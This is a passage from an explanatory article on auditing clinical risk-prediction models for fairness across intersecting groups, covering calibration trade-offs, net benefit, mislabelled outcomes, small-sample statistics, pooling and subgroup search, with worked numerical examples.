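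*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the conflict is general. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among sick people is the same in both groups, and the average score among healthy people is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups.

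A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be the share of a group who are sick, x the average score of its sick members and y the average score of its healthy members. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across the whole group must equal p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging this gives:

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same x and the same y, the left side is the same for both, so p must be too. The exception is a perfect model, where x is 1 and y is 0, so the left side becomes 0/0 and doesn't limit p. In the example, p is 30% for older women and 15% for younger women, so the average score of sick women can differ between the two groups. It is 50% for older women and 30% for younger women.

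The theorem concerns average scores. A hospital can keep calibrated scores and still equalise the miss rate, but only by setting a different cut-off for each group, which means treating people with the same risk differently.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the conflict is. For a model that is calibrated overall, they showed that:

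weighted calibration gap + weighted gaps in average score = mean squared error × (group's share of the sick − group's share of the healthy)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting sick as 1 and healthy as 0. In the example it is 0.1275. Older women make up 67% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, so the total is about 0.027. The calibration gap is zero, so the gaps in average score account for all of that total.

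The identity implies that adjusting a model without changing its accuracy only moves unfairness from one measure to another. Halving the squared error would halve the total, and making the model less accurate to equalise one measure would increase it. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

### Separating case mix from a worse model

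Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform unequally in an audit when the groups differ in *case mix*, meaning how ill their members are and with what. More data or a better algorithm would not remove such a gap.

This casts doubt on one inference from the X-ray research. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease usually had fewer false alarms. They reasoned that random errors would have raised both rates, and concluded that the network was selectively labelling these groups as healthy. But the younger women in the example also have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, even though their scores are perfectly calibrated. The team also calculated the share of patients labelled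 "no finding" who were ill. That share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones.

Differences in disease prevalence do not fully explain the X-ray gaps, though. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs, a model that does not use group membership will have equal error rates across groups but miscalibrated scores within them. But a model that reads images may be able to infer group membership. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal data for 480 X-rays. It identified patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94 and Black women with an AUC of 0.83, while radiologists could barely guess race better than chance. A model that detects that a patient is young may lower its estimate of risk, which is reasonable if young patients are healthier but dangerous if doctors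 have merely diagnosed them less often.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a check that can distinguish between the two explanations. The auditor reweights the comparison patients to give their risk scores the same distribution as those of the group under study, then compares error rates again. If the younger women in the example had the older women's mix of scores, the model would miss 20% of the sick women in both groups, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. A gap that remains after reweighting shows that the same score means different things in different groups. Neither X-ray audit included this comparison.

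A poor model can pass the check. A program that gave every patient the average risk of their group would be calibrated and pass, but it could not tell a sick woman from a healthy one in the same group. The auditor still needs to ask whether another model, or more information about the patients, would do better.

The intensive care results show signs of both explanations. Patients of "other" ethnicity died more often than white patients (17% against 10%). In their subgroups, the model missed few deaths and raised many false alarms, much as we would expect from case mix. For Black women on Medicare, the model missed few deaths and also raised few false alarms, and a higher death rate alone would not produce both. The model may rank risk unusually well in this group, but the evidence comes from only 18 deaths.

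A gap in miss rates is still harmful when it results from case mix. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that equal miss rates remain desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because missed patients go without care. The remedy, however, depends on the cause of the gap. If the scores are miscalibrated for younger women, the developer should correct them. If the scores are well calibrated, the hospital needs new information, such as a second test that can find the sick women among those with low scores.

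### Counting clinical value by group

*Net benefit* measures how much good a model does, which calibration and equal error rates do not. It is the number of cases found minus the number of false alarms weighted by t / (1 − t), where t is the predicted risk above which patients are treated. It works for comparing two models in one population but not for comparing groups, because a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does the most harm where disease is most common.

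Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by including how common the disease is:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + (λ / N) × (cases found − t / (1 − t) × false alarms)

Here p is again the share of the group who are sick, and N is the number of people in the group. The treatment effect, λ, runs from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for one that fully removes the harm of the disease. A result of 1 means the disease burdens nobody in the group, and 0 means everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

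For the older women in the example, with a threshold of 20% and a treatment that removes half the harm, the result is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 × (240 − 0.25 × 160) / 1,000 = 0.80. The next table compares four policies using such results multiplied by 1,000.

| Policy | Older women | Younger women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, nobody treated | 700 | 850 | 150 |
| Flag every woman above 20% | 800 | 875 | 75 |
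| Equal miss rates (60%): flag only half of the high-risk older women | 750 | 875 | 125 |
| Equal miss rates (20%): also flag two-thirds of the low-risk younger women | 800 | 838 | 38 |

The single threshold helps both groups and halves the gap between them, even though the model's miss rate is three times as high for younger women. Each way of equalising the miss rates leaves one group worse off than it is under the single threshold. The last policy finds 60 more sick younger women but adds 540 false alarms, and leaves younger women worse off than if the hospital had no model. An auditor who judged policies by the gap alone would choose this policy, because its gap is the smallest in the table.

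Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on a diabetes model built from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank. The model selected people for a lifestyle programme if their risk of diabetes within five years was above 15%, and the team assumed the programme prevents 58% of cases. With no model, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that used ethnicity as a predictor raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. When the team left ethnicity out, the model underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their figure was 32 lower. Selecting a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but only by harming both groups.

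In a second test, on lung cancer screening, the team looked at neighbourhood deprivation. If the health service could scan everyone above the threshold, serving the most deprived fifth of people well did not conflict with serving the whole population well. The two goals conflicted when it could scan only 3% of people. Giving priority to the most deprived fifth then raised their benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall benefit by at most 0.8. The overall loss was small, but whether the gain justifies it is a value judgement.

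The results depend on the threshold and the treatment effect, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several plausible values of each. The treatment may also work less well in some groups, for example if a lifestyle programme is offered only in English. The formula can account for this with a separate λ for each group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined ethnicity and deprivation one at a time. They warn that small samples limit the analysis of combined groups, and advise focusing on combined groups with a known history of health inequality.

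### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these measures depend on records that correctly identify who was sick. Suppose 100 Black women and 100 white men have a disease, and doctors diagnose all of the men but only 60 of the women. A model flags 80 of the men, 48 of the diagnosed women and 8 of the undiagnosed women. An audit based on the records would report a miss rate of 20% in both groups. The true miss rate for Black women is 44%, and the audit would also count the 8 correct flags among undiagnosed women as false alarms.

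Pfohl and colleagues warn that no analysis of the same records can detect this kind of bias without knowledge or assumptions about how it arose. This applies to the X-ray audits too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used disease labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so disease that a radiologist overlooked would usually be missing from the labels. An auditor can catch some of these errors by comparing the labels for a sample of patients with the results of a more sensitive test, such as a CT scan.

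Sometimes the developer chooses an outcome that differs from the one the hospital cares about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, without using race. Cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need, since sicker patients generally use more care.

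The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program's predictions of cost were well calibrated. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year because they received less of it, so the program's accurate predictions of cost understated their need.

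To estimate the effect on patients, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk patients when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict active chronic illnesses. The team and the manufacturer then tested an outcome that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

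Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black in the Black group, and noted that this prevented them from studying intersections of race and ethnicity. An auditor could extend their check by comparing how ill Black women, Black men, white women and white men are at the same score. The auditor would need to scrutinize the measure of illness as closely as cost, because a count of diagnosed conditions also depends on who gets to see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore looked at blood pressure and laboratory results as well, and found that Black patients were sicker on those measures too, although even these results exist only for patients who were tested.

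## Telling real gaps from chance in small groups

The intensive care model's 60% miss rate among Black women with other insurance, from the previous section, is based on only five deaths. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A table of 30 combined groups nearly always contains a few rates based on similarly small numbers, so its largest gap tends to be wide whether or not the model performs badly for any group.

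### Why finer groups show larger gaps

Part of the increase is simple arithmetic. The miss rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for the combined groups that women belong to:

miss rate for women = w × rate for Black women + (1 − w) × rate for white women

Here w is Black women's share of all sick women. An average can't lie outside the values that go into it, so at least one combined group has a rate as high as the highest single-axis rate, and at least one has a rate as low as the lowest. If both analyses use the same patients, the highest-minus-lowest gap across combined groups can equal the single-axis gap but can never be smaller. Finding a larger gap is therefore no evidence in itself that the model has an intersectional problem. (The rule covers miss rates and false-positive rates. It doesn't cover the AUC, because the AUC for women also depends on how the model ranks Black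 women against white women.)

The rest of the increase comes from sampling. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 20% in every group, and each group has 50 sick patients. The model would miss ten patients per group on average, but by chance it might miss seven in one group and thirteen in another. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest miss rates that an auditor should expect from chance alone.

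| Number of groups | 50 sick patients in each group | 600 sick patients divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 12 | 18 points | 18 points |
| 24 | 22 points | 31 points |

The true gap is zero in every row. The values in the middle column rise because more groups give more chances for an extreme result. Those in the last column rise faster because the groups also shrink, as happens when a hospital keeps subdividing the same data.

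### Measuring the spread without inflating it

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the highest-minus-lowest gap, the highest-to-lowest ratio and the average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries overstated the true differences. Chance errors in the groups' rates cancel out on average, but they still inflate the summaries because the highest and lowest rates tend to be extreme partly by chance, and squared or absolute distances count errors in either direction as differences.

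For the variance, the size of this bias has an exact formula:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average of σₖ²

The term σₖ² is the sampling variance of group k's rate. For a miss rate it is p(1 − p)/nₖ, where p is the rate and nₖ is the number of sick patients in the group. An auditor can estimate each σₖ² from the data and subtract the average:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of estimated σₖ²

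To estimate how much the true rates vary between groups, the auditor subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance, and reports zero if the result is negative. Suppose a model misses 6, 9, 11 and 16 patients in four groups of 50. The rates are 12%, 18%, 22% and 32%, and their variance is 70.7 squared percentage points. The sampling variances average 32.1, so nearly half of the observed variance is probably noise. Subtracting that average leaves 38.5, which lowers the standard deviation between groups from 8.4 percentage points to 6.2.

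The auditor also needs an interval around this estimate, and many would use the bootstrap. This method draws new samples at random from the existing patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Here it makes the bias worse. The original 50 patients already differ from the true rate by chance, and each resample adds a second layer of chance on top. The sampling variance of a resampled rate is therefore almost twice as large:

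2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

Lum and colleagues use a double-corrected estimator, which subtracts the average of this larger quantity from each resample's variance. They tested it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Method | No true differences | True rates spread from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 68% |
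| Double-corrected | 99.7% | 95% |

They then applied the method to a model that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into 5 racial groups, 8 age bands and the 40 combinations of the two. The smallest age band held only 0.1% of the test data. For the true-positive rate (the share of high earners the model identified), the ordinary intervals excluded zero, suggesting clear differences by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it.

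That result doesn't settle whether the groups differ, and a single standard deviation can't show which group is badly served. If 39 groups had a true miss rate of 20% and one had 60%, the standard deviation would be only about 6 points. The correction also works poorly in very small groups. When a model misses nobody in a group of five, the formula estimates that group's sampling variance as zero, even though five patients are too few to pin down the miss rate.

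### The FairLogue audits

Souligne and Subbian's audit of two prediction models shows how hard these gaps are to interpret in clinical data. One model predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within two years. Its developers had already tuned it to reduce differences between groups. Souligne and Subbian tested it on 2,383 patients, 353 of whom had a stroke.

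| Highest-minus-lowest gap | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.094 |
| False-positive rate | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

The combined gap in true-positive rates, 0.094, is about three times as large as the gender gap and five times as large as the racial gap. But if strokes were equally common in all four groups, there would be only about 50 among Black women, 50 among Black men and 125 in each white group. With no true differences between groups of that size, chance alone would produce an expected gap of roughly 0.10 to 0.12 for most plausible true-positive rates, which is slightly larger than the observed gap.

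The false-positive rates are much more precise because they are based on about 2,000 patients who had no stroke. The racial gap of 0.101 is far too large to be due to chance, and dividing each racial group by gender adds almost nothing to it. The best-supported finding in the table is therefore a gap along a single axis, race.

The audit used FairLogue, a toolkit that Souligne and Subbian (2026) built to compare observed gaps with those that arise when group membership is random. The toolkit repeatedly shuffles the group labels among patients, leaving the prediction model and the patients' other characteristics unchanged. It recalculates the gaps after each shuffle to show how large they would be if the labels carried no information. It then reports a *u-value*, which is near zero when the observed gaps do not exceed the gaps after shuffling by more than a margin the user chooses. In the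 stroke audit, the margin was 0.1 and the u-values were close to zero, so Souligne and Subbian concluded that little of the disparity was due to group membership.

Shuffling handles inflated gaps well because every shuffle uses the real group sizes and produces the same inflation. A gap well above the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance. Failing to find such a gap is much weaker evidence that there is no real difference, because a test on few strokes can easily miss one. The result also depends on the choice of margin. If a gap had to exceed another by more than 0.1 to count as unfair, a gap of 0.094 could never have counted, however small the other gap was.

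FairLogue also applies the test to estimated error rates rather than raw miss rates. It estimates each patient's probability of the outcome from their other characteristics and calculates the error rates from those estimates. Like the adjustment for blood tests in the section on scales, this can hide a disparity that patients still experience.

A second example shows the difference between the two kinds of evidence. The toolkit paper audited a model that predicts which patients with glaucoma, an eye disease, will have surgery within six months. Among patients who had surgery, the model identified 78% of white women, 72% of Black men, 66% of Black women and 45% of white men. The largest gap between these groups was 33 points, compared with 8 by race alone and 17 by gender alone, and the u-values were again near zero. Yet if about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, white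 women and white men would each contribute about 45 cases. A 33-point difference would then have a p-value of about 0.001, which is still convincing after allowing for the six pairs of groups. The team duplicated some patients to balance the data, so the evidence is weaker if the test set includes copies.

Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values move towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whether or not the model is fair. They advise reading u-values alongside the raw error rates. In the glaucoma example, the raw rates give a hospital good reason to find out why the model misses so many white men.

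### Intervals for small groups

The stroke audit also cited overlapping confidence intervals as evidence that the groups did not differ. Overlap is a poor test, and an auditor should instead calculate an interval for the difference between the groups. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 sick patients in one group and 33 of 100 in another. The 95% intervals run from 12% to 28% and from 24% to 42%, so they overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 1 to 25 points and excludes zero.

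The usual 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails in small groups. If a model misses none of ten sick patients, the Wald interval for its miss rate is 0% to 0%, whereas an exact calculation gives 0% to 31%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two types of model performed in clinical subgroups and found Wald results unreliable in very small groups. Agreement with the simulated truth improved at around 200 patients.

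Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the method according to the size of the counts. To compare miss rates, an auditor following their rule would count the missed and the detected patients, both in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald interval for the difference in rates. Otherwise, the auditor simulates many pairs of rates compatible with the counts and takes the middle 95% of the differences. They compared this method with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using income and criminal justice data. The fixed rule flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be chance and overlooked smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups.

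An interval can also be used to score and rank models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 3 to 27 scores 3, and a gap whose interval includes zero scores 0. This stops a few tiny groups from dominating the comparison. But a group with very little data will usually score 0 even if the model performs badly for it, so a published table should label such a group "unresolved".

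All these methods assume that observations are independent, but medical data often contain several from the same person. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used 4,282 recordings from 105 people to test speech recognition software. Race and gender appeared to interact (p < 0.001) when they treated every recording as independent, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first. The separate differences by race and gender remained. The X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used had more than five images per patient on average, so an auditor of such data should count and resample patients, not images.

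### Testing many groups at once

Twelve combined groups form 66 pairs. If a model served all twelve groups equally well and the auditor tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about three pairs would look significantly different by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. This is strict, because with 66 tests a result needs a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant.

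The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the expected share of false findings among everything the auditor reports, which is a less demanding standard than Bonferroni's. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose an auditor compares each of 12 groups with everyone else and the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.011 and 0.030, with all the others above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the auditor would report the first three groups, compared with only the first under Bonferroni.

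For a first screening, the second method is usually the better choice, because a false finding takes some staff time to check, while a missed one leaves patients exposed to a faulty model. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, combine it with a simple form of shuffling in an audit pipeline that they tested on synthetic data for 16 diseases. Miss rates are defined only for sick patients, so to test a gap in them, an auditor shuffles the group labels among sick patients only. Comparing the largest observed gap with the largest gap in each shuffle also accounts for the number of groups, so the test needs no further correction.

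Planning fewer tests also helps. If auditors write down in advance that they expect a sepsis score to work poorly for older patients who need an interpreter, they can test that comparison at the full 5% significance level and treat the rest of the table as exploratory.

### How many sick patients an audit needs

Healthy patients contribute nothing to a miss rate, so an auditor should count only the sick ones when judging whether a group is large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true miss rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs approximately this many:

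n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table assumes that the model misses 20% of sick patients in the better-served group.

| Miss rate in the other group | Sick patients per group, one planned test | Sick patients per group, 66 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,090 | 2,470 |
| 30% | 290 | 660 |
| 40% | 79 | 178 |
| 50% | 36 | 81 |

If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs 790 patients to include 79 sick ones. The hospital with 12,000 patients and 120 combined groups, from the section on choosing categories, would have about 10 sick patients per group. With so few, a single planned test would have a good chance of detecting a gap between two groups only if the model missed roughly 73% of sick patients in one and 20% in the other.

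Comparing a small group with all other patients, as Ferrara and colleagues do, requires fewer people in the small group because the larger group adds little uncertainty. Detecting a difference between 40% and 20% then takes about 36 sick patients in the small group instead of 79. But the larger group may itself include badly served groups, which narrows the difference.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found that only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups had enough data for its comparisons. An audit is also more likely to report a gap as significant when the group is larger. Across the 15 social characteristics that Roy and colleagues simulated, the number of significant results had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could detect. They point out that an audit may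 find no significant gaps because no disparity exists, because it looked in the wrong place or because the groups were too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case.

### Borrowing information from other groups

A hospital that can't collect more cases can use the ones it has more efficiently by applying partial pooling, which MAIHDA uses for health outcomes, to a model's error rates.

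Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) used census data in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* to show how quickly groups shrink. Their smallest group had 9,216 people when they divided the data by gender, 963 when they added nationality and 5 when they added race. Their solution, hierarchical logistic regression, closely resembles MAIHDA's second model for yes-or-no outcomes.

To test the method, they measured unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates, and compared estimates from 1% of the data with estimates from the full dataset. On the census data, the average error was 2.105 for raw rates and 0.341 for the hierarchical model, which correspond to getting the ratio wrong by factors of about 8 and 1.4. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the hierarchical model reduced the error less, from 0.541 to 0.393, and a Bayesian main-effects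 model had a lower error of 0.208. The benchmark was the median of all the models' full-data estimates, so it partly reflected the methods being tested, but this can't explain a difference as large as the one in the census data.

A raw miss rate also discards information, because it treats a risk score just below the threshold the same as one far below it. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the scores themselves to fit a second model, the evaluation model, which predicts the clinical model's score from a patient's group, true condition and other characteristics. They then simulate many scores from the evaluation model and use them to calculate the AUC, the false-positive rate or another measure.

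Miller and colleagues tested this method on simulated cardiovascular patients, where they knew the true performance in each group, and on samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. The estimates were generally more accurate than raw ones, with the largest gain in the smallest groups. But when the clinical model's scores depended on interactions between characteristics, an evaluation model with only main effects gave much less accurate AUC estimates than the raw data, even in some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the evaluation model predicts held-out scores in each group. If a simple curve fitted to that group alone predicts the scores better, they revise the model or return to the raw estimate.

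Herlihy and colleagues work directly with each group's raw rate, so their method, *structured regression*, also suits systems that produce no risk score. It chooses estimates that minimise:

Σ (estimate for group a − raw rate for group a)² / σₐ² + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The estimates come from a regression that includes each separate category, each combined group and, optionally, clinical variables such as earlier hospital visits. Dividing by the sampling variance, σₐ², gives large groups more weight. When λ is zero, the method returns the raw rates, and when λ is very large, every group gets the same average. The software chooses the value of λ that best predicts data set aside for testing.

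They also used diabetes admissions, using 73,988 to set the true values and repeated samples of 5,000 as the audit data. One sample contained 2,689 women, 620 of them in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 groups, 8 had fewer than 10 patients. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. All three were more accurate than Miller and colleagues' method, whose intervals were also too narrow, so they contained the true value less often than they should have. The two studies predicted different outcomes and used different models, so the ranking may not hold everywhere. But simple shrinkage seems a sensible default, and structured regression has the advantage of an established way to calculate intervals.

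Those intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, which helps but is far less than a group of six needs. Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether race, age and gender helped to predict each error measure. They clearly did for false-positive rates (p < 0.001) but not for miss rates (p = 0.47). Because the intervals for miss rates were so wide, the team concluded that the sample was too small to settle the question and warned against treating the result as evidence of equal performance.

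### When pooling hides a badly served group

Pooling is least reliable for a group unlike the others (discussed in the section on multilevel models), and in an audit the error can be large. Suppose a model misses about 20% of sick patients in 11 of 12 groups, and true rates typically vary by about 5 points. The twelfth group has 10 sick patients and a true miss rate of 60%, and the model misses 6 of them. A standard pooled estimate for this group is about 25%, with an interval from 16% to 34% that excludes the true rate.

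The raw count supports a different conclusion. If the group's true miss rate were 20%, the chance of six or more misses in ten patients would be 0.6%. Across 12 groups of that size, the chance that at least one would have this many misses is about 7%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but no hospital should ignore it. Miller and colleagues' check might not help, because ten patients are too few to show reliably that the evaluation model fits them badly.

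How much this matters depends on what the hospital will do with the estimates. Pooling will usually give the more accurate answer when the goal is to rank 12 groups by likely miss rate or estimate the overall spread. But to decide whether any group needs protection, the auditor should look at the raw counts first. The auditor can publish the kind of table Evans and colleagues recommend and mark any group where the raw and pooled estimates lead to different decisions.

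The hospital can then retest that group on new patients. The retest is one planned comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. It also removes a bias in the original finding, since a group that stands out as the worst of 12 has probably had some bad luck and will tend to look better the next time. If the true rate is 60%, comparing about a dozen new sick patients from the group with everyone else would give a good chance of confirming the problem. It could take a year or more to see that many patients from a small group, and in the meantime clinicians can read the records of the six patients the model missed.

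## Finding badly served groups and correcting the model

A retest can only confirm a problem in a group the auditor has already listed. The worst-served patients may share a combination of traits that nobody thought to list, such as men under 40 who have Medicaid and need an interpreter. With 20 yes-or-no traits per patient, an auditor could define about 3.5 billion groups by requiring some traits, excluding others and ignoring the rest. That is too many to check one by one, but an auditor can search them by computer, and a developer can correct a model for many groups at once.

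### Searching for groups nobody named

A model can pass every single-axis check and still fail combined groups, as in the first section's four-group example. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The name comes from drawing electoral districts for partisan advantage, but fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it. Standard corrections do not reliably prevent it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common methods often met single-axis requirements but left substantial violations in combined groups.

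Kearns and colleagues proposed a limit that applies to every group in a large collection. Adapted to miss rates, it is:

group's share of sick patients × |group's miss rate − overall miss rate| ≤ γ

Multiplying each group's gap by its share keeps chance gaps in tiny groups from dominating the search. But the search then ranks groups by how many extra misses they account for rather than by how badly the model serves each member.

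| | Women | Older patients who need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients | 50% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 23% | 100% |
| Weighted gap | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| Share of missed patients | 57.5% | 5% |
| Share of detected patients | 48.1% | 0% |

With γ set at 0.01, the smaller group passes even though the model misses every sick person in it. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people that fairness rules are meant to protect. A group whose share is below γ has no protection. The limit can also discourage data collection, since adding patients from a badly served group raises its share and may turn a pass into a fail.

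Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the largest weighted gap is just as hard as predicting, from demographic traits alone, which sick patients the model will miss. If a program can make that prediction, the traits it relies on point to a badly served group. The prediction task is called *agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case of it in a time that stays manageable as traits are added, even for groups as simple as "female, over 65 and on Medicaid". Real datasets are usually easier than the worst case, and the team found that ordinary regression worked well enough as a search tool.

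They also built the search into training, as a game between two programs. The Auditor finds the group with the largest violation, the Learner retrains the model with a penalty for that violation, and the two continue until neither can do better. The resulting system picks one of several models at random for each prediction, so two identical patients could get different answers, which a hospital may find hard to defend. In a test on crime data from American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the method approximately equalised false-positive rates across a very large class of groups while keeping some predictive accuracy. However, each group consisted of everyone whose weighted sum of the 18 attributes exceeded a cut-off, and few people could say who belongs to such a group.

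Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, search only plain combinations of traits. Their measure finds the combination whose share differs most between two sets of people. An auditor could compare the sick patients a model missed with those it detected. In the table, the difference is 9.4 points for women and 5 points for the older patients who need an interpreter, so women again rank first. In this use, the measure always ranks groups in the same order as the weighted gap, because the difference in shares equals the weighted gap divided by m(1 − m), where m is the overall miss rate. The newer measure finds groups that are easier to describe, but it favors large groups as much as the weighted gap does.

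The search uses mixed-integer optimisation, which represents whether each trait is included as a yes-or-no variable and can rule out many combinations at once without listing them. The team set a minimum group size of ten and tested the method on US census data, for example by comparing people with higher and lower incomes, or the residents of two states. The largest problem had more than 5 billion possible groups. The software nearly always found the largest difference within ten minutes.

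Němeček and colleagues also proved that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of traits. For ten yes-or-no traits, their formula still requires about 19,500 people in the smaller set for 95% confidence that the true largest difference is no more than 10 points above the estimate. No hospital should expect to have that many missed cases, although estimates in the census tests stabilized with far fewer people.

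### Checking that the group is real

If an auditor may define groups after seeing a model's errors, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues use this example to explain why a search must be limited to groups with a simple definition. Even then, a long search will find groups in which the model did badly only by chance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of missing each sick patient, whatever their group, and an auditor searches 1,000 groups with 20 sick patients each. The auditor should expect to find two or three groups in which the model missed at least half of the sick patients.

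The remedy is to split the patients randomly in half before the search, look for badly served groups in one half, and test the strongest candidates in the other. If the true miss rate in a candidate group is 20%, the chance that the model again misses at least 10 of 20 sick patients is about 0.3%. Splitting the data also halves the number of sick patients available at each stage, so a small hospital may do better to search all its existing records and test the candidate groups on new patients.

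A confirmed group may still have no social meaning. For example, a model may work poorly for women with pacemakers who arrive at night. The hospital should fix that problem, but calling it an intersectional inequality would require further evidence, such as evidence that night staff respond differently to these women. A reason for expecting errors in the group is weaker evidence if it was written after seeing the result, because people can think of an explanation for almost any group.

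### Correcting predictions group by group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large, possibly overlapping collection. A developer can apply it to an existing model without retraining it:

1. Divide the predictions into bands, such as 20–30%.
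2. For each group and band with enough people, compare the average prediction with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift all of that group's predictions in that band by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and band exceed the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 3 percentage points and 1,000 women have a predicted risk between 20% and 30%.

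| | Women | Average prediction | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women over 65 | 200 | 25% | 80 (40%) |
| Other women | 800 | 25% | 170 (21.25%) |
| All women | 1,000 | 25% | 250 (25%) |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated for women as a whole, so a single-axis correction would change nothing. However, they are 15 points too low for Black women over 65. The algorithm adds 15 points to each of these 200 predictions, so a predicted risk of 22% becomes 37%. If the hospital acts on risks above 30%, all 200 women now qualify.

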